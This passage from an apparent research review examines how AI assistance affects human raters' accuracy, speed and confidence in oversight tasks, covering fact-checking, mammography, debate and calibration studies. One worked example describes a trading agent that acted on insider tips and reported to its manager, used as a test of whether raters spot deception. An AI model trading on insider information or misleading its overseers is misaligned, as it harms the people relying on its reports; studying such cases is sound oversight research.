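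The bonus appeared to help unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people. Their accuracy on these sentences rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (*p* = 0.049). But the bonus did not eliminate over-reliance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. Earlier research had found that higher pay for accuracy reduced over-reliance.

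With the bonus in place, the advantage of showing evidence fell from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The assistant may add less when raters are already trying hard. But the study was too small to establish that the advantage had really shrunk, and the assisted bonus groups worked a week after the unassisted one. The bonus produced no overall gain, which suggests that extra time alone was not enough to produce the improvement seen when raters were shown evidence.

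The payment rule may also have weakened the incentive. If a rater is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 80% accuracy is 42% after six ratings but only 11% after 36. The rule therefore favoured raters who did a few items slowly and then stopped. Paying a small amount for each correct verdict would avoid this.

### Correct judgements per hour

Average time per item and output per hour can support opposite conclusions about whether an assistant makes raters faster, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose one rater takes two minutes per item and another takes ten, an average of six. With an assistant they take four minutes and six, an average of five. If each has ten items to do, the assistant saves 20 minutes. If each works for an hour, the pair finishes 36 items without the assistant but only 25 with it, because it slows the rater who produced most of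 the output.

Differences in accuracy can also reverse the comparison. If an assistant cuts the time per item from four minutes to three and a half but lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%, output rises from 15 judgements an hour to about 17, but the number of correct judgements falls slightly, from 10.5 an hour to 10.3.

Correct judgements per hour is a poor target by itself because it rewards guessing. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no item every ten seconds gets 180 right and 180 wrong in an hour. Subtracting wrong judgements from right ones reduces the guesser's score to zero. The raters who take four minutes and are right 70% of the time then score 6 an hour, and the assisted raters who take six minutes and are right 75% of the time score 5. If some errors are much worse than others, a fuller calculation adds the cost of labour to the expected cost of errors.

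Output rates from different stages of a project are rarely comparable. Jain and colleagues report 25.2 ratings per hour in their first unassisted experiment and 14.8 in a later one where raters had search results and evidence. The later raters saw only sentences on which the AI was less confident, so the drop combines the effects of the assistance and the change in sentences.

### Spending the same twelve minutes

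An organisation can also use its labour to have more raters judge each item. Twelve minutes is enough for three unassisted raters at four minutes each, or two assisted raters at six minutes each. If the three unassisted raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time.

The two assisted raters are each right 75% of the time. They are both right on 56.25% of items and disagree on 37.5%. If a coin toss settles the disagreements, the pair is right on 56.25% + 18.75% = 75% of items, no better than one rater alone. The assistant raised individual accuracy by five points, but the unassisted panel is 3.4 points more accurate than the assisted pair for the same labour.

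The result changes with the budget, partly because a panel with an even number of raters does no better than a panel with one rater fewer:

| Labour per item | Unassisted panel | Assisted panel |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3 raters, 78.4% | 2 raters, 75.0% |
| 24 minutes | 6 raters, 83.7% | 4 raters, 84.4% |
| 36 minutes | 9 raters, 90.1% | 6 raters, 89.6% |

Having two assisted raters judge each item, and adding a third only when they disagree, avoids the wasted vote that comes with an even number of raters. This process is right 84.4% of the time and uses 14.25 minutes on average. Unassisted raters who vote until one answer has three votes are right 83.7% of the time and use 15.6 minutes on average. On these assumptions, the assisted process is slightly more accurate and uses slightly less time, although unassisted raters do better in the simple twelve-minute comparison.

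In practice, raters' errors are not independent, and some forms of assistance make them more correlated. In Xu and colleagues' study, voting barely improved accuracy once raters had seen the model's suggestions. Assistance that withholds the AI's verdict may preserve more of the benefit of voting. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only search results and evidence, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences and the majority was right on 84.5%.

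Jain and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted majority votes with the same number of ratings, but the assisted panels probably used more labour, because every form of help lengthened the task. An equal-cost comparison would add raters to the unassisted panels until the hours matched. It would also include the cost of running the AI, which in this study produced 50 sample answers for every sentence.

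### Workload in the MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, measured both workload and detection under working conditions. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women.

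The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading workload and a 29% increase in detected cancers. The workload figure comes from an interim analysis published in 2023, according to the news site ecancer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

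The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than the standard rate, and it did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

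Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The higher sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the roughly 76 extra detections rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only after follow-up ended, or never have caused symptoms.

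MASAI combined triage with assistance, so it cannot show what either did alone. Triage probably explains almost all of the workload saving. If each risk score covers about a tenth of the mammograms, the triage rule cuts the number of readings per 100 women from 200 to 110, a fall of 45%, close to the reported 44%. The marks could have slowed each reading without changing that count. The extra detections are harder to attribute, because the marks may have drawn attention to cancers and triage gave the second reading to the women at highest risk. A third group with AI triage but no marks would have separated the two effects. A study of an oversight tool that both decides which outputs people review and helps them with the review would need a similar third group.

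### How fast the work feels

People judge their own speed badly. The clearest example comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks with AI allowed or forbidden at random. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but Becker and colleagues found that AI had increased their time by 19%. Outside experts also wrongly expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so its result doesn't show how current tools affect speed.

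The 19% figure comes from the developers' own reports of how long each task took. They erred when they estimated the overall effect of AI, which required them to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Random assignment replaces that guess with a comparison between real tasks.

The larger of the two estimates in METR's follow-up was an 18% time saving, though recruitment problems made both unreliable. Self-reported gains were much higher in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people may use AI for less important tasks that it speeds up. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

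The survey and the trials covered different people and tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure how much people exaggerate. But supporting a rater's impression that an assistant saves time still requires timing the work with and without the assistant.

### Scoring confidence

Researchers usually ask raters to rate their confidence after each verdict. Shi and colleagues used a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident" and converted it to percentages from 0 to 100 in their worked examples. A literal 0% would mean the rater was certain to be wrong, but someone who guesses on a yes-or-no item is right half the time. Asking raters for their chance of being right, from 50% to 100% on such items, is clearer. Researchers can also use separate items to measure how often verdicts with each confidence label are correct.

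Three measures capture different aspects of confidence. The invented example below has 20 yes-or-no judgements in each condition, and raters could choose only 60% or 90% confidence.

| | At 60% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 10 judgements, 6 right | 10 judgements, 8 right |
| Assisted | 4 judgements, 3 right | 16 judgements, 12 right |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A right answer at 60% contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a wrong one contributes (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. At 90%, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.81. For the unassisted raters, the score is

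(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.205

Raters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting their confidence honestly. A rater with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70%, and 0.30 if they claim certainty. The score also depends on accuracy, so it cannot show whether a change came from better verdicts or from more realistic confidence.

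Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration more directly. Researchers group the judgements by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the group sizes. The unassisted raters were right on 60% of the judgements they made at 60% confidence and on 80% of those they made at 90%:

(10 ÷ 20) × |0.60 − 0.60| + (10 ÷ 20) × |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.05

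Confidence ratings can have a low ECE without being useful. A rater who states 70% confidence on every item and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, but the ratings don't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

Discrimination is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The unassisted raters gave 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so there are 84 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 32 pairs and the two tie in 40, so the AUROC is (32 + 20) ÷ 84 = 0.62.

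| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 84% |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With assistance, the raters' accuracy rises by five points and their average confidence by nine, but their confidence no longer indicates which of their judgments are correct.

Twenty judgements are far too few for a real test. Perfectly calibrated raters who split their judgements as the unassisted group did would still show an average ECE of nearly 0.10 by chance. Small samples inflate ECE, so conditions with different numbers of judgements are hard to compare.

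Pooling different tasks can make calibration look better than it is. Suppose raters always state 70% confidence, but are right 90% of the time on one dataset and 50% on another of equal size. The pooled ECE is 0, although confidence is off by 20 points on each dataset. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the confidence of AI models. Rescaling the confidence scores lowered the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. An overseer who handles only one kind of task will face the larger error found within datasets.

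### When confidence decides whose answer counts

Some systems use a router that accepts the rater's verdict or the AI's, whichever has higher confidence. If raters become overconfident, their verdicts will then override the AI's too often. Suppose the AI in the invented example always states 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time, whatever the rater's confidence. The system accepts the rater's verdict when the rater states 90% confidence and the AI's verdict otherwise.

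With unassisted raters, the system uses ten human verdicts, of which eight are right, and ten AI verdicts, of which 7.5 are right on average. Its accuracy is 77.5%, better than the rater or the AI alone. With assisted raters, it uses 16 human verdicts, of which 12 are right, and four AI verdicts, of which three are right. Its accuracy falls 2.5 points to 75%, even though the assistant made the raters five points more accurate.

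Rescaling confidence to match past accuracy can correct overconfidence, but it would not solve this problem because it cannot make confidence distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones again. The assisted raters were right 75% of the time at both levels of confidence, so every verdict would receive a score of 75% and the system would have no basis for choosing. Researchers also have to rescale each condition separately, because 90% from an assisted rater may not mean the same as 90% from an unassisted one.

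Shi and colleagues tested this kind of selection on 1,936 items. Their system kept the model's answer unless the rater's rescaled confidence was higher, and it chose the model on 60% to 70% of items. Raters whose assistant split tasks into parts reported higher confidence than unassisted raters, and the system selected their answers more often. Combined accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unassisted raters (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher), so the study did not establish that this form of help made the combined system better or worse.

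Selection removed most of the gain from assistance on items the model got right, because the system usually accepted the model's answer on those items anyway. On items the model got wrong, the combined system was 1.7 points less accurate with split tasks (this interval also included zero) and 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen three candidate answers.

In one of the study's worked examples, assisted raters were less accurate than unassisted raters, but on average they took longer and were more confident. Raters had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. Three unassisted raters chose correctly in 27 to 80 seconds, with confidence of 50%, 50% and 25%. Three others saw the task split into smaller questions, with Gemini's answers already filled in and favouring the wrong reply. All three chose that reply, taking 57 to 347 seconds and reporting confidence of 75%, 25% and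 75%. Shi and colleagues picked the example from the items on which assistance changed verdicts most, so it is not typical, but it shows why a longer time is weak evidence that raters checked the answers independently.

### Helpfulness and trust

Asking raters whether the assistant helped is easy, and Jain and colleagues collected a three-point helpfulness rating with each assisted verdict. These ratings are a weak substitute for measuring accuracy and time because raters do not know what they would have decided without help. A rater who accepts a fluent but wrong explanation will probably call it helpful. The ratings also have no baseline, since unassisted raters have no assistant to rate.

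Trust is even harder to interpret because more trust is not always better. Raters should trust an assistant on the items it gets right and doubt it on the others, and a single question about overall trust cannot show whether they do.

People may also follow advice they doubt. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and reported to its manager, and raters had to say whether the report was deceptive. The reference answer was no. Three unassisted raters answered no, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which leaned towards yes, all answered yes, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. A survey of trust might have recorded healthy scepticism in these three raters, although they all gave the wrong answer.

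Ratings can still show that an interface is confusing, or that raters will avoid a tool when its use is optional. They are more informative when researchers compare ratings for items the assistant got right with ratings for items it got wrong. If raters find its help equally useful on both, they probably cannot tell good advice from bad, even if the average rating is high.

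## Comparing forms of assistance

An assistant usually gives raters several kinds of help at once. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant, for example, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they show, gives a verdict and states its confidence. If raters do better when they see all of this, any part could be responsible, and a useful part could be making up for a misleading one. Researchers can separate these effects by showing different groups of raters different parts of the same output.

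### Showing some parts and hiding others

The simplest design adds one part of the assistance at a time and compares each group with the one before it. But a part's effect can depend on what else is on the screen. A verdict alone gives raters nothing to check, and adding a fluent explanation may persuade them to accept it. A factorial design tests the combinations. If three parts can each be shown or hidden, there are eight possible displays. Each part appears in half of them, so the same raters can be used for all three comparisons.

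Suppose evidence alone raises accuracy by five points, a verdict alone by two, and both together by three. Adding the verdict to the evidence then lowers accuracy by two points. A study that compared only the combination with no help would find a three-point gain but would not show that evidence alone works better.

Hiding part of the display also leaves raters less to read. If raters do better with the shorter display, the hidden part may have been misleading, or they may have read more of what remained.

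### Ten groups of fact-checkers

For their main experiment, a wave they call T2, Jain and colleagues built the assistant by training a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check one sentence at a time. It splits the sentence into separate claims, finds word-for-word quotations for each, and gives a verdict on every claim and on the whole sentence. Because the output always has this structure, the researchers could easily hide parts of it.

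The researchers divided paid raters, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistant. Another saw only search results (the queries with links and short extracts). A third group also saw the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw the reasoning, the verdict or both, each with or without the confidence figure. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

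The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, fewer than raters got right alone.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

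(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) With the fuller display, raters had the largest gain, nearly 15 points, on sentences where the assistant was right, but they lost about 16 points on sentences where it was wrong. With evidence but no verdict, they had a smaller gain on the first group and no measurable loss on the second.

Search results alone left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%. Accuracy was lowest with the two opposing outputs, at 64.9%, but not significantly lower than without assistance. Neither display changed accuracy much, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. That is plausible for the opposing outputs, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. It is less convincing for the search results, because the raters who saw only those spent the longest on each sentence.

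Hiding the verdict does not completely hide the assistant's opinion. Raters can easily infer the verdict from an explanation that several sources confirm a claim. The quotations may also have favoured the hidden verdict, because the researchers always took them from a run of the model that agreed with the majority of its runs. However, raters who saw the quotations did no worse when the assistant was wrong.

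### How secure the advantage of evidence is

The overall gain from evidence (*p* = 0.023) does not survive a cautious correction for testing nine displays.

The comparisons between displays are weaker still. Raters with evidence did significantly better than those who saw the verdict with its confidence figure (*p* = 0.043) and those who saw opposing outputs (*p* = 0.003). They did not do significantly better than any of the other six assisted groups, including the group with search results alone and the group with the evidence, reasoning and verdicts. The experiment does not establish that evidence without a verdict leads to higher overall accuracy than the fuller display. Only one of these two displays was significantly more accurate than the baseline, but the 3.5-point gap between them could be chance.

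The harm from the fuller displays is much better supported. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts did worse than unassisted raters (*p* < 0.001), whether or not they also saw the confidence figure. Those results would survive the correction, but the result for the verdict with confidence alone (*p* = 0.042) would not. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters over-rely on a verdict only when it comes with something else. But the estimated effect of the verdict with confidence was −0.356 on the log-odds scale, close to the −0.343 for one of the displays they count as showing no significant harm.

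The claim that evidence does no harm is also uncertain. Raters with evidence scored 2.5 points higher on cases the assistant got wrong, but judging by the standard errors for other displays, the true effect could still be a loss of about six points.

The choice of hard sentences matters more than any of these points. Compared with evidence alone, the fuller display made raters about seven points more accurate where the assistant was right and 19 points less accurate where it was wrong. If raters behaved the same way on other sentences, the fuller display would give higher overall accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than 74% of the time, and it was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences in the full dataset. Jain and colleagues also report that some other displays outperformed evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. Their recommendation to withhold the verdict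 therefore suits a system that sends people only the doubtful cases, or one whose main purpose is to catch the assistant's errors.

The assistant is also old, and the sentences came from Gemini's replies in late 2023 and early 2024. A current assistant would find better evidence and make fewer mistakes, but raters might question it less. Even in the original study, the advantage of evidence did not reappear in a later wave with more practised raters.

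The paper also gives two figures for baseline (unassisted) accuracy, 69.3% in the caption to the main results and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The scores for right and wrong sentences average about 67.4%, which supports the lower figure. If the higher figure were correct, the gain from evidence would be four points instead of six.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experiments can also vary when the advice appears. Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI, for example by requiring them to give their own verdict first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that such measures can reduce over-reliance. The idea is that people who have already examined a case can use the advice to revise their view, while people who see the advice first may look only for reasons to agree.

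*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an assistant that gradually failed. The researchers recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. A randomly assigned half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half recorded a verdict before seeing the recommendation and could then change it.

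All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Deciding first did not help, as participants who recorded a verdict before seeing the recommendation scored 52.1% in the last block, against 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. On a yes-or-no item, a wrong recommendation contradicts only correct verdicts, so participants could only lose accuracy by following it. Some of those who decided first must have abandoned correct verdicts, because their score had been higher before they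 saw the recommendation.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it. In the group that decided first, confidence in the initial verdicts fell from block to block, although the accuracy of those verdicts did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI began to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

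Everyone used the reliable AI first and the useless one last, so falling reliability coincided with more time on the task, growing tiredness and the trust built up earlier. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude order effects. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the results of the group that decided first, since its unassisted verdicts did not get significantly worse, even with the mismatched pictures. The other group recorded no unassisted verdicts, so it cannot be checked in the same way.

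A gradual failure is realistic, and shuffling the blocks would remove it. The researchers could have kept the gradual failure and added a comparison group whose AI stayed 90% accurate for all 40 recordings. Another group could have started with the failing AI, to test whether earlier good performance makes people slower to reject bad advice.

The evidence that deciding first did harm is weak. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about seven points, and each block contained only ten recordings, which were the same for everyone. With 24 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. It does show that an initial verdict offers little protection if people give it up as soon as a trusted system disagrees.

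### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. The method depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments with human judges have given mixed results, partly because the experiments compare debate with different baselines.

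Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two null results in 2022. Their questions came from QuALITY, the dataset of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The judges had not read the full story. Those who read an argument for each of two answers did no better than those without the arguments, and a second round of counter-arguments made no difference. Short extracts that people chose from the story did help. Similarly, evidence helped more than argument in the fact-checking experiment.

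Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate under more favorable conditions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, with a small penalty for each extra round. They picked the correct answer 84% of the time.

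The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right 74% of the time with a consultant. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

The study had no group without help, but it hardly needed one, because in 91% of the debates judges began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer and would have been guessing without help. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the researchers introduced the consultancy baseline only in June. Judges learned the correct answer after every session, so they were probably more skilled by then. If so, the ten-point difference understates the advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues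 also found that in 46% of judges' errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, an omission that better debaters could avoid.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Its human experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and pictures of black holes. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

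This result compares judgements before and after the debate, with no control group that simply reconsidered the question. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score. The published figures imply that 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If those 23 changes had been random, the expected gain would have been about four points, compared with the 16 observed. Random changes therefore explain only part of the improvement, but people who reconsidered without reading a debate might also have improved by more than chance would predict.

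The consultancy group is an imperfect substitute because its members chatted with the AI, while the debate group only read. Pay also differed, averaging £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The final accuracies, 48.8% for consultancy and 57.6% for debate, could differ by chance. The changes in accuracy differ more clearly, by about 19 points, but the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 2 to 36 points.

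| Experiment | Comparison | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Judges without the arguments | No improvement | About the same |
| Jain and colleagues | Unassisted raters at the same time | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | One expert, right half the time; added partway through | 84% | 74% |
| Carro and colleagues | The same judges before the debate | 57.6% | 41.3% |

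The experiments in which judges could have answered reasonably well without help found no benefit from debate. These experiments also used the shortest debates and did not let judges ask questions, so the judges' ability to answer without help may not fully explain the result. The most informative next test would randomly assign judges to a full debate, a second look without help, or the evidence from the debate without its arguments.

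### Research after seeing the AI's answer

A consultant who is wrong half of the time is an artificial baseline. In ordinary use, an AI gives the answer it favours and is usually right, so a rater has good reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that a useful form of assistance should outperform this ordinary arrangement, known as "open consultancy", and that researchers should also compare the assistance with simply accepting the AI's answer. They ran two studies on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language also used in their *FindTheFlaws* datasets. In both studies, the model's own answer was right on 75% of the questions.

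In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and answered again. A randomly chosen half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

The arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy, but they made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. On questions where that answer was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate (*p* < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

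Classifying answers only as right or wrong hides how participants reached them. The researchers had recorded the model's answer to each question beforehand, and participants were right on 72 occasions when the recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer during the conversation and supported the correct one. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. These strategies are closer to real oversight, though they may stop working against a model that is consistently wrong.

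The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers who had done well on a trial version, and paid each at least $840 to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Participants stated an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what exactly a Lojban word means.

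The lists of suggested questions did not help. Participants who had them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without. The experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the result may reflect the mediocre quality of these lists as much as the value of guidance in general.

Ten other people did the same research without an AI answer and also averaged 73%. They were not randomly assigned, and with so few people the margin of error is nearly nine points either way, so this comparison cannot establish whether GPT-4's answers helped or hurt. The spread of scores is more informative. The ten scored between 50% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them outperformed all 106 participants in the main study. Among people who saw GPT-4's answer, the standard deviation was only four to six points, as would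 be expected if most of them followed an assistant that scores 75%. Seeing its answers may have raised the scores of weaker researchers and lowered those of stronger ones.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who checks a wrong answer will often find that several of its claims are true, and may take this as support for the conclusion.

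Their design cannot isolate that bias, because misleading search results could make people more confident in a wrong answer even if they had not seen it beforehand. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to see GPT-4's answer before doing their research and others to see it afterwards. If confirmation bias is at work, those who saw the answer first should be more confident in it when it is wrong. This would also test cognitive forcing better than asking for a quick initial guess, since participants would have gathered evidence before seeing an AI answer that conflicted with theirs.

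In the same paper, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from the successful sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People were less often right on the exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the pattern is also consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model, a less flattering explanation for the experiment's success. That strategy outperforms both the person and the model only if people know things the model does not.

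### Predicting displays that nobody has tested

Testing every possible display would take too many raters. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to predict the results of many displays from a single experiment. The method applies when the question is yes-or-no and the AI states a probability, such as a 70% chance that a statement is true.

The method relies on a curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see the AI's probability *x*. To estimate it, the researchers show people the exact probability on many cases and record how often they are right at each level. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, on their assumptions, finding the best design requires no other information about human behaviour. The curve already includes the effects of laziness, distrust and poor reasoning.

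Here is an invented example in which half of the cases have an AI probability of 50% and half have one of 90%:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People's accuracy, *V*(*x*) | Accuracy of accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 70% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |

If people see the exact probability, their accuracy is 65% on the 50% cases and 87% on the 90% cases, an average of 76%. A vaguer display could label all the cases "probably true". People who understand the label should treat it as a probability of 70%, the average of the two, so the method predicts an accuracy of 72%. The exact figure is better here because accuracy rises faster at higher probabilities. If people relaxed when the AI was confident and scored only 75% on the 90% cases, average accuracy with the exact figures would be 70%, and the vague label would be better.

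The last column shows when to accept the AI's answer without human judgment. That answer's accuracy is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. In the example, involving people lowers accuracy on the 90% cases and raises it to 65% on the 50% cases. The best policy therefore accepts the AI's answer on the 90% cases and sends the rest to people, for an average accuracy of (90% + 65%) ÷ 2 = 77.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues tried this on online fact-checking, using probabilities from GPT-4o. They estimated the curve in one experiment, predicted the results of five policies, and tested those policies in a second experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and showed people its probability on the rest, but hiding that probability worked about as well. When people had to decide every case, seeing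 the probability clearly helped, and a three-level signal helped about as much as the exact figure.

When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by copying its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this shortfall mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement, since participants gave the AI's probability roughly the weight it deserved. Participants also tried less hard when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on accuracy.

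The predictions assume that the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that statements it rates at 70% are true 70% of the time. They also assume that the curve stays the same under every display policy. This second assumption would fail if, for example, people who see only doubtful cases came to distrust the AI and ignored its figures.

The method would also fail if the cases the AI is unsure about are harder for people too. Suppose half of all statements are true. Hiding the AI's probability is then equivalent to showing 50% every time, so the method predicts unassisted accuracy from the cases where the AI's probability was 50%. If those cases are unusually hard for people, the prediction will be too low. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, unassisted majority votes were right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those on which the AI had low confidence. The accurate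 predictions in the second experiment suggest that such problems were small for Agarwal and colleagues' statements, but the method would need to be checked again for other tasks.

The experiment also varied only how much people learned about one number. A curve measured with probabilities alone cannot predict how raters will respond to quotations or an argument, because those give them information about the case itself. Researchers could measure a separate curve for each kind of content, such as a probability with evidence or with reasoning, then use the method to decide which cases should get which display.

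A related approach is to limit how often help is available. *Should I stay or should I show?* (September 2026) studies a policy that decides, item by item, whether to reveal the AI's prediction. In its human experiment, participants can get help on at most 6 or 14 of 20 items, and either the policy or the participant chooses which ones. Its other comparisons include revealing predictions at random, which is a useful control for any selective assistant because it separates the benefit of choosing the right items from the benefit of showing help on that many items.

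Agarwal and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the effect of a stronger AI without recruiting new participants. They replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design still sent some statements to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from the newer model exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

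## How learning is mistaken for assistance

During a study, raters get better at the task, learn how good the assistant is, or stop doing work that it does for them. Researchers who compare raters at different stages of these changes may credit the assistant with an improvement that would have happened anyway, or miss one that it caused.

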